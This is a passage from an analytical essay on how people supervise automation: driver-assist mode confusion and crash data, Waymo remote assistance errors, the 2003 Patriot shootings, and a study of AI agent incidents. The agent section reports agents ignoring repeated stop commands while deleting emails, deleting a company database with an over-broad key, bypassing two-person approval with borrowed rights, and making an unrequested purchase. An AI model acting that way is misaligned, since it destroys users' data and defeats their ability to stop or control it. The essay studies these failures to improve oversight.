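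Two studies of the Tesla Model S describe mode confusion directly. For *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?* (2018), Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed people using Autopilot on public roads and observed mode confusion, as well as behaviour that suggested complacency and too much trust. For *Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017), Endsley recorded her own experiences over six months of driving. She reported mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes and a greater tendency to become distracted. One driver is a very small sample, but Endsley had spent decades studying how people lose track of automated systems, so less expert owners can probably become confused too.

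Neither study gives a reliable rate of mode confusion per thousand miles. Mode confusion is also hard to observe, because a driver who is wrong about which mode the car is in looks like any other driver until the car does something she doesn't expect.

### What owners think the car can do

Many regular users overestimate what their cars can do. In an IIHS survey published in 2022, 53 per cent of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of people who used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Users of all three systems were more likely to eat, text or do similar things with the automation on than when driving unassisted, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*.

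Technology may not explain the differences between the brands. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, while the Nissan system in the survey did not, and General Motors and Tesla may attract buyers who were already more enthusiastic about automation. Answers about feeling "comfortable" are also only an indirect measure of behaviour, although they agree with what the cameras recorded.

A later IIHS survey asked owners how their systems responded when they steered. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver makes a small correction within the lane, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car. Among 1,260 owners, drivers using BlueCruise or ProPILOT Assist were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than drivers of the other two to take their hands off the wheel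 in stressful situations, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*.

The choice of cars makes this result more persuasive than an ordinary comparison of brands. Ford and General Motors both allow hands-free driving, while the Nissan and Tesla systems both require hands on the wheel, and each pair has one cooperative system and one that switches its steering off. The difference between hands-free and hands-on systems therefore cannot by itself explain the result. But the online survey recorded what owners said about situations rather than how they acted in them, and other differences between the brands could also matter.

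### Missing crashes and missing miles

Crash reports depend on what the manufacturer finds out. Tesla receives data from its cars over the mobile network, mostly when a crash sets off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. A damaged antenna or a weak signal can also stop the data from reaching Tesla. The agency found crashes in which Autopilot was on but Tesla's system had not notified the company.

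Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned have less automatic reporting and learn of crashes mainly from customer claims. A raw count can therefore make Tesla look worse than a company that hears about fewer of its crashes. NHTSA recognised this problem, so it also compared the circumstances of individual crashes.

Even mandatory crash reports can arrive late. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports after the company submitted some late reports in a single batch and others gradually. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Analysts who counted recent crashes before those reports arrived would have seen a false improvement.

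The public often sees less crash information than the regulator does. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash for which the published report shows that driver assistance was on, but other details are withheld. Police records are also incomplete, because officers usually fail to note that a driver was using a phone, according to research IIHS published in August 2026. Researchers who use these records to study distraction will undercount it, whether or not automation was in use.

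The largest gap is in mileage data. To calculate a crash rate, an analyst needs the miles people drove with the system on, preferably divided by road, weather and time of day. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model. Those figures would help, but they would not separate miles driven on an empty motorway in sunshine from miles driven on a wet one at night.

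### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

Insurance records avoid some of these problems because owners file claims whether or not the car was automated at the time. In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, compared claims for the same models with and without various features. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding ProPILOT Assist did not reduce claims further. BMW's partial automation also had no significant benefit beyond that of its other safety features, according to IIHS (2024).

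These claims included many low-speed bumps in places where hardly anyone uses partial automation, which could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino's *Convenience or safety system?* (2024) therefore used police reports from 17 states and covered only rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways and similar roads. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

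At first, the Nissan system appeared to help. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, the rate of rear-end crashes was:

- 49 per cent lower with collision warning and emergency braking
- 54 per cent lower with adaptive cruise control as well
- 62 per cent lower with ProPILOT Assist

The last two figures imply about 17 per cent fewer crashes with ProPILOT Assist than with adaptive cruise control (0.38 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.83). Lane-departure crashes were 44 per cent less common in cars with ProPILOT Assist and lane-departure prevention than in cars with neither.

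Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers rarely use ProPILOT Assist there, and below 37 mph its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, the benefit should have largely disappeared on these roads, but it was just as large. Something else about the cars or their drivers probably explained the benefit.

Better headlights may help explain why Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had lower crash rates. These cars were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. But in other IIHS research, better headlights reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15 per cent, so they probably don't explain the whole difference. People who pay for a premium package may also drive more carefully.

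Cicchino found no significant effect of partial automation on lane-departure crashes in BMWs. She could not study rear-end crashes because the cars with partial automation also had a better emergency braking system.

These studies are good evidence against a large benefit, but they could easily miss a small one. The records show whether a car had the system but not whether it was on. If owners used partial automation for a quarter of their motorway miles, and it prevented a fifth of the crashes they would otherwise have had on those miles, their total motorway crash rate would fall by only 5 per cent. The same dilution could hide a modest increase in risk. The studies also cover cars from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may perform better or lead drivers to pay less attention.

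Research on General Motors' Super Cruise is mixed. Cicchino cites a study by LeBlanc and colleagues in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. Leslie and colleagues found no meaningful difference in crash risk between cars with and without the system. Less frequent hard braking could result from smoother driving, but it could also result from drivers failing to see hazards.

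### The manufacturers' claims

The benefit appears much larger in Tesla's safety figures. The company's *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2024 lists one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.29 million miles when Tesla drivers were not using it. By these figures, cars on Autopilot went about 5.5 times as far between crashes.

Much of that difference could come from the roads. In 2021, according to Cicchino, Americans drove 26 per cent of their miles on interstates, but only 10 per cent of crashes happened there. The crash rate on other roads was therefore about 3.2 times as high:

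(90 ÷ 74) ÷ (10 ÷ 26) ≈ 3.2

If people used Autopilot only on interstates and drove manually everywhere else, it would appear more than three times as safe as manual driving without preventing any crashes. People also drive manually on interstates, so the true distortion may be smaller. Cicchino cites an analysis by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving and concluded that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than the company had reported.

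Besides road type, driving conditions may differ, because drivers may switch the system off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, and those harder miles then count as manual. Tesla's figures also cover mainly crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, which leaves out most minor ones. The company counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on within five seconds of impact. This is sensible and would include the last-second disengagements at emergency scenes, but it could leave out 12 of the 55 override crashes in NHTSA's earlier batch, which happened five seconds or more after the automated steering cancelled.

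Tesla has also made broader claims about FSD. NHTSA asked the company to justify 15 public statements, including a post that using FSD "makes it even safer" and one from its chief executive, Elon Musk, that the system can operate in all conditions. When a driver asked whether he could text while using it, Musk replied that it depended on the surrounding traffic. The agency wants to know whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more automation than the car has. Owners who believe such statements could become more overreliant on the system, which would make it less safe.

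Ford and other manufacturers emphasise that their systems do not replace the driver. But NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy considers the systems mainly a convenience, and accused the industry of marketing them as safety improvements that let drivers turn their attention elsewhere. At a hearing in March 2026, she showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat closes her eyes and pretends to conduct an orchestra, WDBO reported.

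Driverless cars are easier to assess because nobody has to work out whether the automation was on. In July 2026, IIHS researchers reported that Waymo's vehicles had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). That result does not apply to partial automation, because a Waymo has no driver who must notice when the system fails without warning and take over.

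For partial automation, even perfect mileage data would leave out most successful handoffs. A driver who sees a stopped lorry and brakes has prevented the kind of crash that NHTSA counts, but no police officer or insurer hears about it. If drivers rescue the car 999 times for every crash, the 211 frontal crashes are rare lapses in a demanding job, but if they rescue it only nine times, supervision fails in one emergency out of ten. The crash files are compatible with either rate. To find out which is right, researchers would need a representative sample of takeovers by drivers, with video of the road ahead to show which ones prevented a crash.

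## Cases where the human can only answer a question or order a stop

The drivers in NHTSA's crash files could steer and brake, even if they did so too late. Other supervisors can only answer a question or order a stop. A remote worker answers questions from driverless taxis, an air defence crew decides whether to let a missile launch go ahead, and the user of a software agent can tell it to stop. All three depend on the machine for most of what they know about the situation.

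### What remote assistance does

In remote assistance, remote staff answer a driverless vehicle's questions or suggest a path without driving it directly. *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the system used by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Agents don't watch the cars continuously. When a situation is ambiguous, the software sends a request, an agent replies, and the software uses or rejects the advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

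Robotaxi and driverless lorry companies gave more detail in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator, early in 2026. Waymo wrote that agents do anything from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An average reply takes "a matter of seconds", and the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. The car controls its own braking and swerving throughout.

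Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff over a vehicle. May Mobility's agents can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

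A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows the arrangement working roughly as Waymo intends. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a parked car, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that an agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. No remote agent could have helped in the second before the impact, and the design did not require one to.

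### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up pupils in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a bus showing these signals, and an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. This sequence comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video.

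Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo, now stopped, sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

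A person chose the wrong answer, and the car acted on it before anyone corrected it. The car had already stopped, which was the right thing to do. Without an answer, it might have stayed stopped, or its software might have started it moving anyway.

The NTSB has not described what the agent saw or how long the reply took. Cars passing between the Waymo and the bus could have briefly blocked the cameras' view, and a still picture could have caught the bus's lights between flashes. If the agent was looking through the car's own cameras, anything that made the scene hard for the software to classify could also have misled the agent.

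Senator Markey's office suggested that the agent may have received an outdated picture because of a slow connection, or may not have held a US driving licence. Neither seems likely to explain this case. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and the bus's signals had been on long enough for several cars to pass, so even a picture a second old would probably have shown much the same scene. The staff without US licences work in the Philippines, and this agent was in Michigan.

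The wording of the question may have contributed, because it covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent who recognized the school bus but missed the lights would answer "No", and so would one who mistook it for a city bus. A one-word answer did not let the software distinguish these errors or compare the agent's reason with its sensor data.

### How one answer can outweigh the car's caution

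Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice. Its letter gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. That car had clear evidence of its own against the suggestion. The car in Austin could have judged the agent's advice only by knowing the fact it had asked about.

A simple calculation shows how a generally reliable adviser can remove justified caution. Suppose the software puts the chance that it faces a school bus with active signals at 70 per cent, and agents answer such questions correctly 99 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance becomes:

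(0.70 × 0.01) ÷ (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.99) ≈ 0.023

The software now estimates the chance at about 2 per cent, so a car that requires 95 per cent confidence before moving will move. Waymo has not published how its cars use an agent's answer, so these numbers only illustrate the problem.

The 99 per cent figure is also probably too high. If the software settles most requests, those left for a person are likely to be harder than average, and agents will be less accurate on them. Even a 2 per cent chance may be too high to accept. Waiting behind a delivery van that looks like a school bus delays the car by a few seconds, whereas driving past a real school bus could kill a child.

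### Waymo's account and the unfinished investigations

Waymo had already recalled its software for a similar fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off before its signals had ended. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November 2025. The January incident came eight weeks later. The recalled fault and the agent's answer led to the same violation in different ways, so a better rule for when the software may set off would not by itself have prevented the January incident.

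When asked about the NTSB's account, Waymo said it appreciated the agency's work (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). The company had earlier refused the school district's request to suspend its service around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision. He also said Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year in the district (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

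People often pass stopped school buses, and five did so on 12 January. But by then the district had counted about two dozen violations by Waymo's cars. That number can't be compared with 10,000 without knowing how many times each group met a stopped bus, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos.

The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause. CBS News reported in January 2026 that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

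### When many cars ask at once

In December 2025, a large power cut switched off traffic lights across part of San Francisco. Lung and Carlson reported that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic. Waymo explained in a blog post that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm. The power cut caused a spike in these requests and a backlog of unanswered ones. Waymo said its cars still got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

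One agent for 43 cars is enough if the cars need help at different times. But if 700 cars request help at once and each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle only 140 requests a minute. The last car would wait five minutes, even if no car in any other city needed help. Some cars would move on to the next dark junction and join the queue again.

The handoff came late because a single cause led many cars to need help at once and there were too few agents to answer them. This could happen without any agent making a mistake. Waiting for an answer also stopped being safe when so many cars did it. One car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but hundreds can close the roads that fire engines need. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* states that the stalled cars did block emergency vehicles, and that a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin was called away from the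 scene to move a stalled Waymo by hand. The magazine gives no source for either claim.

A fallback manoeuvre has to be judged for the whole fleet as well as for a single vehicle. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that if no specialist responds, an Aurora driverless lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. That should work for one lorry, but whether it would work for fifty on the same stretch of road depends on how much room there is.

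### What the senator's inquiry found

The inquiry that produced these letters came from Markey's office, not a committee, though it is often called a Senate investigation. The office wrote to seven companies in February 2026, and its main finding was that none would disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo, the only one with remote staff overseas, argued that the number of requests was not material because its cars resolve most of them without an answer.

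That is a fair objection to counting requests, but the company could have disclosed how many answers its cars acted on. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars act on wrong answers every week or only a few times a year. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. If agents were right 99.9 per cent of the time and the cars acted on one answer every 1,000 miles, the cars would act on four wrong answers a week. At one answer every 100,000 miles, they would act on about two wrong answers a year.

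The office gave more attention to delays in the connection. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Delays of this size matter a great deal for remote steering but less for answering a stationary car's question, since reading and thinking already take the person several seconds. The office had stronger grounds for doubting the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, because the Austin car had followed such advice. On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry.

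### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the first two weeks of the Iraq war, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that launches missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies them by features such as speed, height and flight path. The crew must order each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires at objects it has classified as threats unless the crew stops it.

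On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it on their screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and it appeared to be coming straight at them. The system sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power. The crew fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

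According to a summary of the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the crew had about one minute to decide. They had followed the rules for self-defence, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered many types of missile from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The crew also had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area, because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

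The crew's minute was far longer than the seven seconds that many drivers get in takeover experiments, but they could do little with it. A driver can look through the windscreen, whereas the crew had only a symbol and a missing reply, and both pointed to a missile. Waiting would have been right if the target was a Tornado, but possibly fatal if it was a real missile, which at 900 metres per second covers 54 kilometres in a minute. Automation bias may have played a part, but the crew had little contrary evidence to overlook.

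On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, describes the launch in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was lost, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When the false track appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. On this account, the order was meant only to prepare for a decision to fire, but it removed the last barrier to a launch. As in the destroyer crew's transfer of steering, an order that sounded correct had an effect that the people giving it did not expect.

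The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It credited the system with success against Iraq's ballistic missiles and gave three reasons for the friendly-fire incidents. The electronic identification of friendly aircraft had performed badly, the batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace, and the procedure for operating the system was largely automatic. The board wanted changes to the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

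The board also pointed out that the system had many chances to make a mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. If each flight came within range of 25 units, the computers classified friendly aircraft about a million times, so even an error rate of one in a million would be enough for one mistaken alert. Iraq launched few missiles. A crew who saw a missile symbol therefore had more reason to doubt it than the system's overall accuracy would suggest.

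Involving people more is a weaker remedy than it sounds. According to the British account, the crew that fired on the Tornado were already involved, since they decided to fire. They needed a second source of information and narrower criteria for the warning. For the F/A-18, a mode that required a separate order for each launch would have helped directly.

### Software agents and the 695 incidents

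A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing code or sorting a mailbox. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how people lose control of such systems. They began with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents and searched them by product name, tag and title. After removing duplicates and cases that did not fit their definition, they had 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

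Two researchers read a random 200 of these incidents and grouped them by what had gone wrong between the person and the system. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, they had 12 types of failure. They also sorted each incident by the system's autonomy, which was low if the person took part in each step, as in a chat, and high if the system acted by itself between the points where a person was involved. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents and high in 242. They agreed well when they coded a fifth of the incidents separately.

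Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the other databases' entries would contain about 230 missed incidents, so the 695 incidents found are roughly three-quarters of the relevant ones. All 23 fit the existing types of failure.

Two of the 12 types concern attempts to intervene:

| | No timely intervention | Intervention or handoff failure |
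|---|---|---|
| What happened | The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | Someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, and it did not work |
| All incidents (of 695) | 60 | 42 |
| High autonomy (of 242) | 54 | 17 |
| Low autonomy (of 453) | 6 | 25 |

The researchers separated the two types because the incidents differed in what the user could have done. The first type roughly matches a late handoff, and the second a blocked override.

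Sixty of these 695 publicly reported incidents, or 9 per cent, involved no timely intervention. We can't infer from this how often users fail to intervene in time when they need to, because nobody reports the occasions when they succeed. An incident can also belong to several types, so adding 60 and 42 does not give the number of incidents in which intervention failed.

The difference between 54 out of 242 (22 per cent) and 6 out of 453 (1 per cent) is large. A plausible explanation is that autonomy takes away the time to intervene, but Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from the size of such gaps. Most high-autonomy incidents are recent, and journalists may be more likely to report an agent that wiped a database than one whose user stopped it.

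The types are also broader than their names suggest. Many of the 25 low-autonomy intervention failures are conversations in which a chatbot carried on after the user objected, such as when the companion app Replika sent unwanted sexual messages. The study classes an agent's export of 45,000 customer records as "no timely intervention", although the system logged the export only after the data had left, so the failure was apparently not visible while it was happening. The counts are therefore only a rough guide to how often the emergencies described here occur, even within the databases.

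### An inbox that kept emptying

One of the 17 incidents involved a director of AI alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI systems follow people's intentions. She was using an agent built on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act on a person's accounts. When she saw it begin to delete emails in bulk from her Gmail inbox, she sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but it kept deleting. She had to get to her computer to shut down the program, and by then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

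She noticed the problem, understood it and responded at once, so closer attention would not have helped. She sent her commands through the same channel as her ordinary instructions. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against other requests, whereas shutting down the program does not depend on the agent's cooperation. In most of the incidents where people regained control, they did so from outside the conversation, for instance with a second device or through an administrator.

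A working stop button would not always be enough. In another incident, a coding agent deleted the main database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent used an access key that its owners had issued for managing web addresses but that could also delete data. Someone watching the screen would have had to read the command, recognise what it would do and stop it within that time. Restricting the key would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to react.

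### Approval, veto and silence

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish two kinds of supervision that people often confuse. In one, the system cannot act until a person approves. In the other, it acts by itself and a person can interrupt. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend requiring approval for decisions with serious consequences. A system that still acts when nobody responds has the second kind of supervision.

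| | Waymo's remote assistance | Patriot | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person is asked | A narrow question, such as yes or no | Whether to fire at, or spare, an object the computer has already labelled | Often nothing, or to approve a step |
| What one person covers | About 43 cars on average | One battery, with many aircraft in range | One or more agents, each taking many steps |
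| Can the action be undone? | The car can stop again, but a collision cannot be undone | No | Only if copies or a delay exist |
| If nobody answers | The car waits, pulls over or resolves the question itself | Semi-automatic: no launch. Automatic: launch | The agent usually continues |

When a supervisor is likely to be too distracted or overloaded to respond, requiring approval is safer than relying on a stop order, because the machine will not act without an answer. Requiring approval gives much less protection against a wrong answer. The agent in Michigan and the crew who shot down the Tornado both had to make a decision and made the wrong one. Each relied on a description supplied by the machine and had few ways to check it.

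Approval also takes time, and a person who approves hundreds of harmless steps may stop reading them. Wang and colleagues warn that a checkpoint can become a formality. It can also fail because no one is asked to approve. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro took over an engineer's access rights while fixing a fault, and those rights let it bypass the usual requirement for two people to approve a change. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

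Whether an action can be reversed matters more than whether a company has the human answer a question or order a stop, and designers can often make actions reversible in advance. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had been able only to report prices, the same misunderstanding would have produced only a list of prices. An email agent could move messages to a folder for a week before deleting them, which would give its owner time to intervene. A Patriot crew facing a real missile can't have that delay, so it has to rely mostly on the target being classified correctly.

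## Trials of design remedies

A car approaching a stopped lorry cannot delay the collision the way an email agent can hold messages for a week before deleting them. Carmakers have tried to keep the driver attentive, warn her earlier, make it clearer whether she or the car is driving, or have the car stop by itself. Researchers have tested parts of these remedies, mostly in simulators, and crash investigators have seen some of them fail on the road.

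### Monitoring the driver's hands and eyes

Some driver monitoring systems measure torque, the turning force the driver applies to the steering wheel. They can miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel, and a weight hung on the rim can register as a hand. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit an articulated lorry near Williston, Florida. According to the NTSB, Autopilot had been steering for 37 minutes of that trip but had detected torque for a total of only 25 seconds.

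A gaze camera gives more direct evidence because it tracks the driver's eyes and head to determine which part of the car she is facing. Ford's BlueCruise uses both methods in its hands-on mode, where the first warning appears after 15 seconds without torque. In hands-free mode, it uses only the camera.

BlueCruise's camera starts a timer when the driver looks away from the windscreen. After five seconds, the car shows a message on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If she is already looking at the instrument panel, the message appears first and the chime follows three seconds later. If she still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes.

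The timer's settings matter as much as the camera. Euro NCAP's criteria are stricter than Ford's settings in the two crashes of 2024:

| Driver's behaviour | Ford's system | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No running total | Counts as distraction after 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
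| Holding a phone | No detection | Detection at set positions on the steering wheel |

The San Antonio driver's last alert came 8 seconds before impact. The three-second limit would have triggered it at least two seconds earlier, but that would have helped only if he had then kept watching the road. It is less clear whether the running total would have produced another alert. That depends partly on whether he looked up for two unbroken seconds between the last alert and the start of the gaze recording, 5 seconds before impact.

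The NTSB's phone test revealed a problem that no timer can fix. When the man in the test looked at the top of the steering wheel, the system correctly classified his gaze as "Instruments", but when he looked at a phone held there, it classified him as watching the road. The test involved only one man in a parked car, so it can't show how often this happens in traffic.

Euro NCAP's phone test places the phone between 9 and 11 o'clock or between 1 and 3 o'clock on the wheel, below the view through the windscreen. A car could apparently pass and still classify a driver looking at a phone at 12 o'clock as watching the road.

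IIHS checks how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat it. Both IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors. But they disagreed about some cars they had both assessed, so a good rating is only a rough guide to how well a system keeps a driver attentive.

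### Whether alerts restore attention

The Philadelphia driver received an alert 26 seconds before impact, and the San Antonio driver also received one in the last half minute before the crash. Each alert may have brought the driver's eyes back to the windscreen, but neither driver responded to the stopped car.

The test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues is better evidence that drivers can look at something without paying attention to it. Drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it because they expected the car to handle it, and a gaze camera would have rated them as attentive.

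Ford's camera also doesn't detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate function detects drowsy driving from variations in steering, but it doesn't work when the automation is steering, which is when a tired driver has least to do.

Two crashes don't show that alerts are useless. To measure their benefit, researchers would have to present a hazard shortly after an alert and compare how often drivers responded with and without the alert. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances and can distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. It considers warnings a weaker approach than designs that keep the driver involved.

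### A ten-second warning and a fallback

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed. The United Nations adopted it in 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h, then raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025, *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*). It applies in countries that have agreed to use UN vehicle regulations; the United States is not one of them.

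Karakaya's doctoral thesis, *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (2024), describes the procedure as it stood in 2023. When the car approaches a limit, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". The limit may be expected, such as a motorway exit, or unexpected, such as a load fallen from a lorry. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. After at least 10 seconds, it begins a fallback manoeuvre, braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in its lane, or changes lane first if that is less risky.

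The distances below assume that the car holds its speed until the fallback begins and then brakes at the maximum rate.

| Stage | Time after the request | Distance covered from 60 km/h | Distance covered from 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest point for a stronger warning | 4 seconds | 67 metres | 144 metres |
| Earliest start of the fallback | 10 seconds | 167 metres | 361 metres |
| Standstill | About 14 seconds at 60 km/h, 19 at 130 km/h | 201 metres | 524 metres |

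The rule normally makes the car wait 10 seconds for the driver before it starts to stop, though it may start sooner after a severe fault. This doesn't guarantee that she has 10 seconds before she reaches a hazard. To give her the full 10 seconds at 130 km/h and still stop this gently, the car has to detect a situation it can't handle from more than half a kilometre away. That is easy for an exit marked on a map, but much harder for a box lying in the lane.

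If a collision is imminent, the car carries out an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. Karakaya describes an emergency manoeuvre as braking that demands more than 5 metres per second squared. If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a fallen load 200 metres ahead and brakes immediately, it needs 3.3 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it detects the load at 120 metres, it needs 5.4, which makes this an emergency manoeuvre. At 80 metres, even hard braking at 7 metres per second squared is too little, and the car hits the load at about 49 km/h. In the last two cases the driver cannot help unless she happens to be watching, so her safety depends on how early the car detects the load.

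### When the driver and the car disagree

During the transition, the driver can take over by turning the wheel with enough force for long enough, by holding it while braking or accelerating, or by only holding it if the car detects that she is attentive. But the car may block an input that would cause an imminent collision.

This design deliberately blocks the driver's override, and expert bodies disagree about whether to allow that. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute holds that a driver must always be able to override continuous automation. SAE International lets designers make Level 4 cars refuse a takeover to reduce the risk of a crash. The block helps a driver who is about to swerve into a car in her blind spot, but not one who is swerving to avoid a motorcyclist that the sensors have missed. The better rule depends on whether drivers or sensors are more often wrong at such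 moments, which may depend on whether the driver has been watching the road or has just looked up from a film.

Karakaya ran four studies of these transitions, including a video survey and tests of blocking or allowing the driver's inputs. He concluded that drivers intervene mainly because the car's manoeuvre differs from the one they want. For example, a driver may want to overtake an obstacle when the car is programmed to stop behind it. If she intervenes after the fallback has begun, she and the car may steer in opposite directions. Karakaya found that targeted help, such as decision support based on the traffic in neighbouring lanes, could reduce the risk of a collision in some circumstances.

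### How much warning is enough

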